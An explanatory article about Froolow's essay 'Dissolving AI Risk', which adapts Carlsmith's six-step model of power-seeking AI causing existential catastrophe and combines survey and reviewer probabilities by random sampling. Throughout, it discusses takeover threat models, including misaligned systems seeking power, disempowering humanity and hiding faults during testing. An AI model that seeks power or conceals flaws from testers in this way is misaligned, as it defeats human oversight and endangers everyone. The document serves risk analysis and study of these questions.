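# How Froolow turned survey answers and reviewers' estimates into inputs for Carlsmith's AI risk model

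## Carlsmith's six steps and the question Froolow adapted them to

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is an essay about the chance that an artificial intelligence escapes human control and humans permanently lose the power to decide their future. Its author, a health economist who writes as Froolow, posted it in October 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Froolow estimated the chance at about 1.6%, compared with the 15% estimated by the readers Froolow most wanted to persuade.

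Calculating a figure like 1.6% takes a model that breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, and numbers for each step. Froolow adapted the model from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and got the numbers from a survey of 42 people. The title of Froolow's essay refers to a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord "dissolved" the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens, by accounting for how little anyone knows about the quantities in the calculation.

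Froolow works on models of whether medicines are worth their cost, a field where systematic analysis of uncertainty is standard. In an earlier essay, Froolow urged effective altruists to adopt the same practice. The judges of a criticism contest liked parts of the essay but thought Froolow had not shown why the practice matters in areas with less measurement. Froolow therefore chose AI risk as a worked example, but admitted to having knowledge of the field that was perhaps a decade out of date, and so looked for someone else's model.

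### The contest question

Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about a few probabilities. Froolow addressed the probability that, if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its future potential because people lose control of the AGI. The fund defined AGI roughly as AI that could replace human workers cheaply in any job, or AI that changed the world as profoundly as that would.

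The fund's answer was 15%. An analysis that moved this to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. An analysis that convinced the fund the answer was 1.6% would therefore have qualified for the larger prize. The 15% was the personal judgment of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund. He meant it as betting odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of the bet.

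Beckstead had also said he was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis. He found the individual probabilities reasonable and the overall probability perhaps somewhat low, and he expected to change his view if someone showed him that the steps deserved much higher or lower probabilities. This gave entrants with a method for handling uncertain numbers a reason to apply it to Carlsmith's model.

FTX then filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grantmaker, ran a smaller contest as a "spiritual successor". Froolow's essay, entered under the name Alex Bates, won a third prize of $25,000 there. Schukraft (2023) reported the result in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* and added that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

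### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy. It is about AI systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain by holding power over people.

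In Carlsmith's model, six things have to happen for these systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The probability of each step is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
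4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to civilisation: 95%.

The total is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

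The third and fifth steps, both at 40%, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected that perfect control over a system's objectives would be very hard, but he was unsure how often a dangerous system would still look good enough to deploy. He thought that testing should expose many problems before deployment, and that a system hiding its faults on purpose is a fairly specific thing to expect. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human power everywhere. The first step rests on forecasts of AI progress that he did not argue for in the report, and he encouraged readers with other forecasts to use their own number.

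Each of the six is a *point estimate*, a single number with no range around it. Carlsmith treated them as uncertain. His central estimate of the total moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low or high values for every step. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Froolow could find no revised figures for the separate steps, so the 2021 numbers were still the only ones available to use in a model.

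### What Froolow changed

Froolow rewrote Carlsmith's six steps to fit the contest's question, which is similar to Carlsmith's but differs in important ways.

| Carlsmith's chain | Froolow's chain |
| --- | --- |
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | No such step: the chain starts with AGI already invented |
| Strong incentives to build them | Strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real-world tasks |
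| Safe systems much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | Much the same, with the word "initially" added |
| No such step | Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with actions catastrophic for humanity |
| Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | AGI meets inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage |
| Power-seeking disempowers roughly all of humanity | Much the same |
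| This is an existential catastrophe | Much the same |
| Everything happens by 2070 | No deadline for the catastrophe |

Froolow dropped Carlsmith's first step because the contest asks what happens if AGI arrives. Keeping it would lower the total to account for worlds without AGI, which the question already excludes. Without that step, Carlsmith's own estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.9% (5.1% divided by 0.65). Froolow described the fund's 15% as about three times Carlsmith's figure, but it is closer to twice when both assume that the technology exists. The gap may have closed by 2022, because Carlsmith raised his total above 10%. If he left his first step at 65%, his new figure given APS systems was above 15%.

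The effect of dropping the deadline is harder to work out from Carlsmith's numbers. The contest kept 2070 as the latest date for AGI to arrive but put no limit on when the catastrophe might follow. In Carlsmith's model, systems first built in 2065 have five years to escape control and disempower everyone, and a disaster in 2080 does not count. Carlsmith said that later dates would raise his numbers, as would assuming that advanced systems get built, but he did not say by how much for each step.

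The added step has a weaker justification. The contest asked only about loss of control, and the fund treated people's misuse of AI as a separate danger. Carlsmith's 5% already excluded misuse, though Froolow mistakenly believed that the model mixed the two. Carlsmith's third and fourth steps concern systems that seek power because of problems with their own objectives, and in a note to his total he excludes scenarios where AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways.

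The added step serves a purpose because Froolow worded the next step more loosely than Carlsmith did. Carlsmith required unintended power-seeking and a trillion dollars of harm, while Froolow asks only whether AGI will get the power to cause a lot of damage, so a deliberate attack could count if nothing excluded it. But the added step excludes every world in which somebody sets an AGI to a catastrophic task, including worlds where the attack fails and a different system later escapes control, which would count under the contest question. Since the steps are multiplied together, any answer below 100% on the added step lowers the total.

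These changes explain why Froolow could not simply use the numbers that Carlsmith and the reviewers of his report had already published. Froolow could easily drop the first step, but could not remove the 2070 deadline from probabilities that reviewers had estimated with it in mind. The reviewers had also given no number for the new step. The misreading of Carlsmith undermines only this second reason. The deadline alone meant that the old figures were answers to a different question, and Froolow kept them as a check on the survey.

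### The search for other numbers

Before settling on Carlsmith, Froolow searched the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site with a long history of writing on AI risk. Froolow was looking for authors who laid out the steps between the present and a catastrophe, explained how the steps connected, and gave each one a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 paper and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, two of the best-known works in the field, didn't qualify because neither attaches probabilities to a chain of steps.

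Eleven sets of estimates met the search criteria. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten came from reviewers of his work, who supplied their own probabilities without significantly revising his steps. All eleven therefore share essentially the same structure.

Froolow also asked forum users what the search had missed. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), posted on 2 October, Froolow said Carlsmith's was the only end-to-end model with numbers found so far. One reader linked to a spreadsheet of the reviewers' estimates, which Froolow had not seen. Another pointed to Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a project to map the arguments in much finer detail, and agreed that there were few models of the kind Froolow wanted.

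The other promising source was a public database that Michael Aird had announced in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). He built it because people kept basing large decisions on one informal survey from 2008. Froolow found about twenty estimates relevant to individual steps of Carlsmith's model, most of them in Aird's database. Froolow used them to build a trial version of the model, but then left most of them out.

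In the May 2020 copy of the database, Aird (2020) lists mostly estimates of total risk, not of the steps in between, and the totals measure different things. Toby Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The 5% from the 2008 survey is for human extinction by 2100. Paul Christiano's 10% is how much a failure to align AI would reduce the future's expected value. Aird warns users about these differences and adds that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had talked to each other or seen each other's figures.

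The few entries on single steps come closer but don't quite fit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, estimated about a 30% chance that the first thing people try works and nobody has to solve an alignment problem. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, estimated about a 30% chance of having good and competitive alignment techniques by the time they matter. Both estimates are relevant to Carlsmith's third step, but that step compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, and nobody had asked either researcher about that comparison. Using their figures as inputs would have meant guessing their answers, and Froolow surveyed people instead.

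### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of average

Froolow's essay is about *parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model. If one person gives the fifth step 40% and another gives it 90%, the analyst wants to know how that disagreement affects the total. *Structural uncertainty*, by contrast, is uncertainty about whether the model has the right steps, connected in the right way.

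Carlsmith recognized the second kind. He noted that AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his steps turned out false, so the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also worried that people may be reluctant to assign very high probabilities, in which case each extra step would push the total too low. As a partial test, he condensed the argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

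AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a later list that draws on Aird's, includes a breakdown that differs more from Carlsmith's model. In it, the forecaster Peter Wildeford in 2023 divides the future into scenarios and adds up the probabilities of the bad ones. Adding another route to disaster raises his total, whereas adding another condition to Carlsmith's product lowers the result. Froolow had only the product to work with, and left a proper treatment of structure for another essay.

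When many people give different answers, the choice of average can change the combined result a great deal. The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the probabilities divided by how many there are. The other relevant average uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1/99, or about 0.0101.

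Suppose one person says 1% and another says 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. To get the *geometric mean of odds*, average the logarithms of the two odds and undo the logarithm, which for two people is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(0.0101 × 1) ≈ 0.1005.

Converting back with odds / (1 + odds) gives a probability of about 9.1%, just over a third of the arithmetic mean. The calculation doesn't work for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log odds are not finite.

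Froolow preferred to summarise people's answers with the geometric mean of odds, because the ordinary mean is almost the same whether someone answers 99% or 99.99%, even though 99.99% is a far stronger claim. The headline figure of 1.6% was calculated this way.

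## The two sets of estimates and how they were cleaned and adjusted

On 9 October 2022, Froolow (2022) posted *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, asking readers to spend about ten minutes on a questionnaire about the steps between AGI and catastrophe. Froolow also counted readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten as part of the community being surveyed.

Froolow used the answers from all 42 survey respondents, the *full survey set*, for the main result. Fourteen respondents described themselves as fully or marginally expert, and Froolow analysed their answers separately as the *expert subgroup*.

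The averages below come from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. All except the product are geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities. The product is the six averages above it multiplied together.

| Step, given that AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened | All respondents | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI initially much harder to build than misaligned but attractive AGI | 72.8% | 75.6% |
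| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophic actions | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains access to something that lets it do great harm | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total risk, asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The two groups differ most on disempowerment, which is whether people could still stop a misaligned AI once it had real power. Putting the experts' 75.9% for this step into the "all respondents" column raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, which accounts for more than half of the gap in the totals. Froolow thought the step explained almost all of it. Adding the experts' answer on deliberate misuse brings the product to 27.6%. The "all respondents" column also includes the experts, so it understates the disagreement. If nobody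 skipped the question, the other 28 people averaged about 46% on disempowerment.

People's answers were consistent on average but not individually. Froolow took the closeness of 18.7% and 23.2% as a sign that people had answered consistently. But Froolow later multiplied each person's own six answers together, averaged the results, again with the geometric mean of odds, and got about 2.3%, a tenth of the 23.2% people gave when asked directly. At least some respondents must have given a total far above what their own steps implied.

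### Cleaning the answers

Most of the cleaning was routine. About a third of respondents typed "50%" where the instructions called for "50", and a validation question at the end of the form let Froolow catch these cases. Others typed explanations into the answer box. One person gave a past year for the invention of AGI and explained that this was deliberate because they thought AGI already existed.

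Froolow changed the substance of only two kinds of answer, turning 0% into 1% and 100% into 99%. The geometric mean of odds needs some change of this kind because a single 0% would make the average 0%, whatever the other 41 people answered, and a single 100% would make it 100%. After the change, 41 answers of 50% and one of 0% average to about 47%.

Froolow's justification was that people who write 0% or 100% mean "almost completely certain". Froolow offered a $1 bet at a billion to one to anyone who meant those figures literally.

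The rule changes an answer of 100% to 99%, with odds of 99, but leaves an answer of 99.9% as it is, with odds of 999, so the less certain person counts as more certain. Froolow admitted this was slightly inelegant but expected it to make no material difference to the main result. That seems right at the high end, since multiplying a chain by 0.99 or by 0.999 gives nearly the same total. It can matter more at the low end, where an answer of 0.1% cuts the total to a thousandth but an answer of 0% cuts it only to a hundredth. Replacing 0% with 1% raises the estimated risk, so this replacement can't be the source of Froolow's low figure.

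### Faults in the questions

Froolow, who had designed surveys only as a hobby, later thought this one had several faults. The worst, in Froolow's view, was that it didn't tell respondents whether to allow for the chance that another disaster would destroy humanity first. Some did, and others assumed that none would, so Froolow expected the answers to be slightly too high on average.

Some of the survey's wording was ambiguous. Respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and one of them, Thomas Kwa, objected to the disempowerment question in a comment under the forum post. The question starts with "a Misaligned AGI" and asks whether "it will scale (in aggregate)" until it disempowers humanity. Kwa answered 70%, but thought the first AGI deployed will probably be too weak to take over, and that different systems could become strong enough days or years later. For a sufficiently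 capable misaligned AI, Kwa's figure was above 80%. Experts and non-experts disagree most at this step, and part of that gap may come from how they read the question.

Kwa also criticised two questions that asked for dates. One asked for the year when someone would invent a reliable test for misalignment, and Kwa pointed out that people might not trust such a test. The other asked for the year when someone would find a method that provably creates aligned AGI, and Kwa replied that solving alignment needn't involve a proof. Neither date enters the six-step product, so these objections don't affect the headline figure.

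Respondents could enter only one number for each step. Froolow chose this deliberately, planning to get the range of uncertainty from the differences between people. But some respondents said that their views had two peaks, which one number can't express. For example, someone torn between 1% and 99% would enter 50%, the same answer as someone who thinks the probability really is 50%.

The survey also left out one of the contest's conditions, that AGI arrives by 2070. Seven people expected AGI after 2070, and three more expected it in 2070 exactly. Froolow found no significant difference between the earlier and later groups and kept everyone. But the later group was so small that only a large difference was likely to show up.

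Some people skipped questions, so the average for one step can come from a different set of people than the average for the next.

### Who answered

The respondents were volunteers from a few overlapping online communities. Froolow had meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers in the field post, but left it out after misreading some notes.

A survey from the previous year suggests what a more specialised group would have said. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. Forty-four replied. The first question was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. The second question was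 how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. The lowest answer to either question was 1.9%.

Bensinger's second question is the closer match to Froolow's, but it is broader because it covers any drastic loss of value and doesn't assume that anyone builds AGI. Bensinger also warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. Still, both groups put the risk in the tens of percent when asked directly, so an unusually optimistic sample can't explain Froolow's 1.6%.

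Froolow based the main result on all 42 people instead of the expert subgroup for three reasons. There was no objective definition of an expert. Froolow had set up the expert filter mainly in case the non-experts' answers didn't make sense, but they did. The full set's product was also closer to the Future Fund's 15% than the subgroup's was.

The first reason is a good one, especially since people chose the label "marginally expert" themselves. Froolow also suspected that people who already find AI worrying are the ones who become experts. The third reason is weaker, because agreement with the fund doesn't show that the answers are accurate, though it does make the full set a convenient starting point for showing the fund how uncertainty affects its estimate.

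### The reviewers' estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers did much more work than a ten-minute form requires. Open Philanthropy had asked them to review a draft of his report, and the public versions of their reviews give their reasons as well as their probabilities.

Carlsmith's list now has twelve reviewers, but Froolow counted ten. Froolow first saw the spreadsheet of their estimates on 2 October 2022. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review on 14 October and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so Froolow's ten were probably the other ten. Their answers were:

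| Carlsmith's step | Reviewers giving a number | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 10 | 10% | 70% | over 99% |
| Strong incentives | 9 | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 8 | 0.1% | 45% | 80% |
| High-impact failures | 9 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 9 | 0.5% or less | 50% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 8 | far below 0.1% | 77.5% | 98% |
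| Total by 2070 | 10 | 0.00002% | 2% | over 77% |

The highest total, almost four million times the lowest, came from Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected civilisation to respond incompetently even if alignment turned out not to be very hard. He also objected to the format. He thought that survival, not catastrophe, required many things to go right, and he merged several of Carlsmith's steps into two estimates of 95% each. The lowest total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who was sceptical that AI would permanently disempower humanity and wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all.

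Most of the disagreement in between also has specific causes. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the probability of the disempowerment step at 20% because he thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, and that even uncorrected ones might have values only subtly different from ours. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 95% because he expected AI to advance quickly and thought the world might get no useful warning before a disaster.

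The extremely low answers come from two people. Thorstad gave the 0.1% on alignment and the 0.5% on disempowerment. An anonymous computer scientist answered "<<1%" on disempowerment and "<<.1%" on the final step. According to a note in the spreadsheet, this reviewer may have misread the final step. Without these two people, the lowest answers are 15% on alignment, 20% on disempowerment and 50% on the final step. Anyone who uses the full set in a model also has to pick an exact number for "<<1%" and decide what to do with Soares's merged steps.

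LessWrong readers of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argued about the low numbers. One found Thorstad's total laughable, and another replied that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle. A third commenter, whose point is more relevant to Froolow's method, noted that giving a step in a chain 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, so very high answers are fairly harmless, while a very low answer decides the total by itself. The commenter concluded that people should be more hesitant about low answers. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, wrote that he was a little surprised that his own answers multiplied out to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent.

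### Multiplying the odds by 1.5

Froolow used Carlsmith's and the reviewers' estimates in two forms. The *unadjusted reviewer set* contains the estimates as they gave them, for catastrophe by 2070. For the *adjusted reviewer set*, Froolow tried to approximate what the same people would have said if asked the contest question, by setting the first step to 100% and multiplying the odds of every other step by 1.5.

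Take Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment. The odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.667. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%. His five remaining steps change from 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to about 85.7%, 50%, 73.6%, 50% and 96.6%. The products are:

before: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

after: 0.857 × 0.50 × 0.736 × 0.50 × 0.966 ≈ 15.2%

The adjustment brings Carlsmith's estimate to almost exactly the contest's 15%. That match is the only support Froolow offered for using 1.5. Froolow called the step completely ad hoc, with "no methodological justification", and noted that it would erase any correlation Carlsmith intended between his estimates and any differences in the quality of his evidence for them.

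Applying the same factor to every step is hard to defend in detail. Removing the 2070 deadline gives AI systems more time to escape control, which is a reason to raise the estimate for the disempowerment step, but it has much less bearing on whether disempowerment would count as a catastrophe. The adjusted set still lacks the step Froolow added for deliberate misuse.

The adjustment does little to bring the reviewers closer together. Multiplying everyone's odds by 1.5 adds about 0.41 to each person's log odds, so the distances between people on that scale stay the same. Thorstad's total, assuming that APS systems exist, rises about fourfold but is still only around one in a million. The adjusted set is therefore useful for checking whether wide disagreement also produces a low result in a different group of people, but it can't confirm the level of risk, because Froolow had already moved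 that level to match the fund's.

Froolow used the survey rather than this set for the main analysis, as decided before seeing any results. Froolow acknowledged that it would have been easy to present this set as the main analysis afterwards, since its result fell between those of the two survey groups.

### Answers from superforecasters

Part of a third set of estimates existed when Froolow ran the survey, but it wasn't public. The Future Fund had started a project in which Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed, and the results came out in 2023. The superforecasters first answered alone, then debated the questions with each other and with additional superforecasters before a final round.

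| Carlsmith's step | Median of the 21 working alone, September 2022 | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total by 2070 | 0.3% | 1% |

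After discussion, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three. Their 5% estimate for disempowerment is far below the 57% from Froolow's respondents, though the two questions differ in wording and deadline. Very low answers were more common among the superforecasters than among the reviewers. Seven of the 21 initially gave disempowerment 1% or less. One of them gave 0%, which Froolow's cleaning rule would have raised to 1%, ten times the 0.1% another superforecaster gave.

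The superforecasters also answered a question very close to the contest's, but with 2200 as the deadline for the catastrophe, and their median was 6%. That is nearly five times the risk of about 1.3% once APS systems exist that comes from dividing their 1% total on Carlsmith's version by their 80% for the first step. Froolow's adjustment only about doubles Carlsmith's figure. The later deadline is probably not the only reason for the difference, because the superforecasters also treated AGI as harder to build than APS systems, giving it a 40% chance of existing by 2070. But if rewording the question had the same effect on Carlsmith's reviewers, multiplying their odds by 1.5 was too small a correction.

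## From separate answers to a distribution of total risk

Froolow combined the survey answers using a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which applied it to the Drake equation. The equation gives the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way as the product of seven factors: the rate at which stars form; the fraction of stars with planets; the number of habitable planets per system; the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology; and the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Researchers usually put in one best guess for each factor, and many get a number so high that our failure to detect any civilisations seems paradoxical.

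Sandberg and colleagues blamed the paradox on treating the guesses as certain. They gave a simplified example with nine factors that multiply to the chance of intelligent life arising at a star. Each factor was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion, and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance that the galaxy is empty. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws. Some draws contain several small factors, which make the product so small that intelligent life is unlikely to arise at any of the 100 billion stars. The expected number of inhabited stars is still 100, because other draws give far more.

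The wider the range for a factor, the more it can change the product. If estimates of a probability run from 40% to 60%, choosing the highest instead of the lowest multiplies the total by 1.5. If they run from 0.1% to 60%, the same choice multiplies the total by 600, and a high value at another step can't make up for a very low one.

### Published estimates and chosen curves

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first collected published estimates of each factor. They drew one estimate per factor at random, multiplied the seven, and repeated this many times. The products had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below one. Someone who took these estimates seriously would therefore see roughly a one in three chance that humans are alone in the galaxy.

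They then did a separate calculation with probability curves based on their own reading of the science. For most factors, they treated every order of magnitude within some limits as equally likely. A civilisation's lifetime, for example, could be anything from 100 years to 10 billion. For the rate at which life starts, they used a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The share of results below one rose to 52%, though the mean was still 27 million.

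Drawing from published estimates can't give a factor a value below the lowest published one, so any overconfidence in the field carries over into the result. Chosen curves can go lower, but the result then depends heavily on the people who choose them. Froolow used only the first method, drawing from survey answers instead of published estimates.

Froolow thought AI risk suited the method because the total is a product of conditional probabilities, people's uncertainty about them can span orders of magnitude, and one outcome is enormously different from the rest. Froolow conceded that the uncertainty probably spans fewer orders of magnitude than for some parts of the Drake equation. The Drake equation also differs in giving a number of civilisations, while the paradox is about the chance that this number is zero. If the real possibilities are ten billion civilisations and none, knowing that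 the average is five billion doesn't help much in estimating that chance. Froolow's product is already a probability, which matters for the choice of average.

### How Froolow drew the answers

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the procedure for the main result is:

1. Take the cleaned survey answers as six lists, one for each step.
2. Draw one answer at random from each list, without regard to who gave the answers drawn from the other lists.
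3. Multiply the six answers. The result is one *synthetic estimate* of the total risk.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 synthetic estimates.
5. Summarise them with averages and with the share that falls in each band of risk.

If all 42 people answered all six questions, their answers can be combined in about 5.5 billion ways. The chance that all six answers come from the same person is about one in 130 million, so practically every synthetic estimate mixes the views of several people.

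A case with two steps is small enough to list in full. Suppose three people answer 10%, 60% and 95% for one step, and 20%, 60% and 90% for the other. There are nine possible products:

| | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **10%** | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| **60%** | 12% | 36% | 54% |
| **95%** | 19% | 57% | 85.5% |

The arithmetic mean of the nine products is 31%, the geometric mean of odds is 23%, and the median is 19%. Only two of the six answers are below 60%, but five of the nine products are below 20%. Any product that includes the 10% answer is at most 10%.

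Froolow sampled directly from the survey answers rather than from a curve fitted to them. Froolow had tried fitting beta distributions, which are curves between 0% and 100% whose shape depends on two numbers. The method of moments picks those numbers so that the curve has the same mean and variance as the data. This method had worked well on the adjusted reviewer set, but on the survey answers it gave curves that Froolow found implausible, perhaps because so many answers were extreme.

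In the small case, a beta curve fitted in this way to answers of 10%, 60% and 95% is lowest at around 45% and climbs towards 0% and 100%, where nobody answered. Drawing from it would produce many values near zero that no respondent had given. The smooth lines in Froolow's charts are for display and do not affect the 1.6%.

### The result for the full survey set

The 5,000 synthetic estimates have a geometric mean of odds of about 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of about 9.65%. About half are below 3%, and about 5% are at 50% or higher.

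The 1.6% is a slight approximation. Froolow used a substitute for the direct formula and judged it close enough, because the formula requires a 5,000th root that Froolow's computer couldn't take. A reader pointed out that averaging the logarithms avoids the problem.

The reported share of very low results also varies. Froolow wrote that 38% of the estimates fall below 1% and another 13% or so fall between 1% and 3%, but a commenter who read the chart gave 33.2% for the share below 1%. Chance variation between runs of 5,000 draws would rarely move that share by more than a point or two, so the text and the chart probably come from different versions of the model. Froolow's preferred summary was that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The figures in the text only just support this, since they put about 51% of the estimates below 3%. If the share below 1% is 33.2% and the share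 between 1% and 3% is still 13%, the total is about 46%, which is less than half.

Low totals are common because a single low answer is enough to make the total low. By Froolow's count, 19 of the respondents' roughly 250 answers were below 10%. Each synthetic estimate combines six sampled answers, so nearly 40% of the estimates should include at least one answer below 10%. Replacing the survey average of 57% for disempowerment with 10%, while keeping the other five averages, reduces the product from 18.7% to 3.3%.

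The total risk is high only when all six draws are high. For their product to reach 50%, each draw has to be around 89%, or some have to be higher to make up for lower ones.

Froolow also compared the answers behind risk estimates below 3% with those behind estimates above 35%, to see which steps separate low totals from high ones. Answers on incentives were similar in both groups, but alignment answers of 20% or less were common in the low group and almost absent from the high one. Froolow took this to mean that learning the true alignment probability was 20% or less would be good evidence that we live in a low-risk world.

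Arithmetic guarantees part of that contrast. A product of probabilities can't be higher than its lowest factor, so no total above 35% can include an answer of 20%, on alignment or any other step. The rest depends on how often people in the survey gave low answers to each question. Froolow concluded that deliberate misuse and disempowerment were the most informative steps, and recommended more research on disempowerment, since deliberate misuse isn't about loss of control.

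Froolow warned that these charts are easy to misread because the two groups differ so much in size. The commenter read the main chart as showing 7.6% of the estimates above 35%. Estimates below 3% are therefore more than six times as common, so an answer that makes up the same share of both groups would still usually come from a low total.

### Experts, reviewers and a check with almost no disagreement

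The expert subgroup and the adjusted reviewer set showed the same general pattern, with somewhat higher risks. In each, about 35% to 40% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, compared with about half in the full survey set. The experts' estimates were the most evenly spread. Their geometric mean of odds was the highest, followed by the adjusted reviewer set's and then the full survey set's. The arithmetic means were roughly in line with the Future Fund's 15%. Froolow concluded that the community's best estimate, once uncertainty is included, is around 3% or lower.

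The low end of the adjusted reviewer set may come almost entirely from the four extremely low answers that Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist gave. If Froolow entered each of these once, along with the answers from Carlsmith and the other reviewers, about 37% of the synthetic estimates would contain at least one of the four. Any estimate containing one is at most about 1.5%, even after the odds adjustment. These estimates would account for nearly all of the 35% to 40%.

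With the unadjusted reviewer set, low totals were again much more common than high ones. Froolow used this to argue that the survey's faults weren't producing the pattern. The result supports that argument, but it is weaker evidence about the level of risk. The unadjusted set still includes Carlsmith's first step, so some of its low totals reflect doubt about whether anyone will be able to build advanced AI by 2070.

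Froolow also tested whether the procedure would produce low totals from any input. Froolow made 20 variations of each of Carlsmith's own six probabilities, all within 1% of the original, and ran the same sampling on them. The result was almost exactly Carlsmith's 5%.

This result was almost inevitable, because even if all six numbers moved by a full percentage point in the same direction, the total would stay between 4.6% and 5.7%. The check is good evidence that the spreadsheet multiplies correctly and that the skew arises only when the inputs really disagree, but it isn't evidence that mixing different people's answers is the right way to represent that disagreement.

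### Why 18.7% became 1.6%

Froolow presented the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, but the two figures also come from averaging at different points in the calculation. Froolow got 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and then multiplying the six averages, and got 1.6% by multiplying the individual answers first and then taking the geometric mean of odds of the products.

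The same calculations can be done on the small case with two steps:

| Calculation | Survey | Small case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 35.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 31.2% |
| Multiply individual answers, then arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 31.2% |
| Multiply individual answers, then geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 23.2% |

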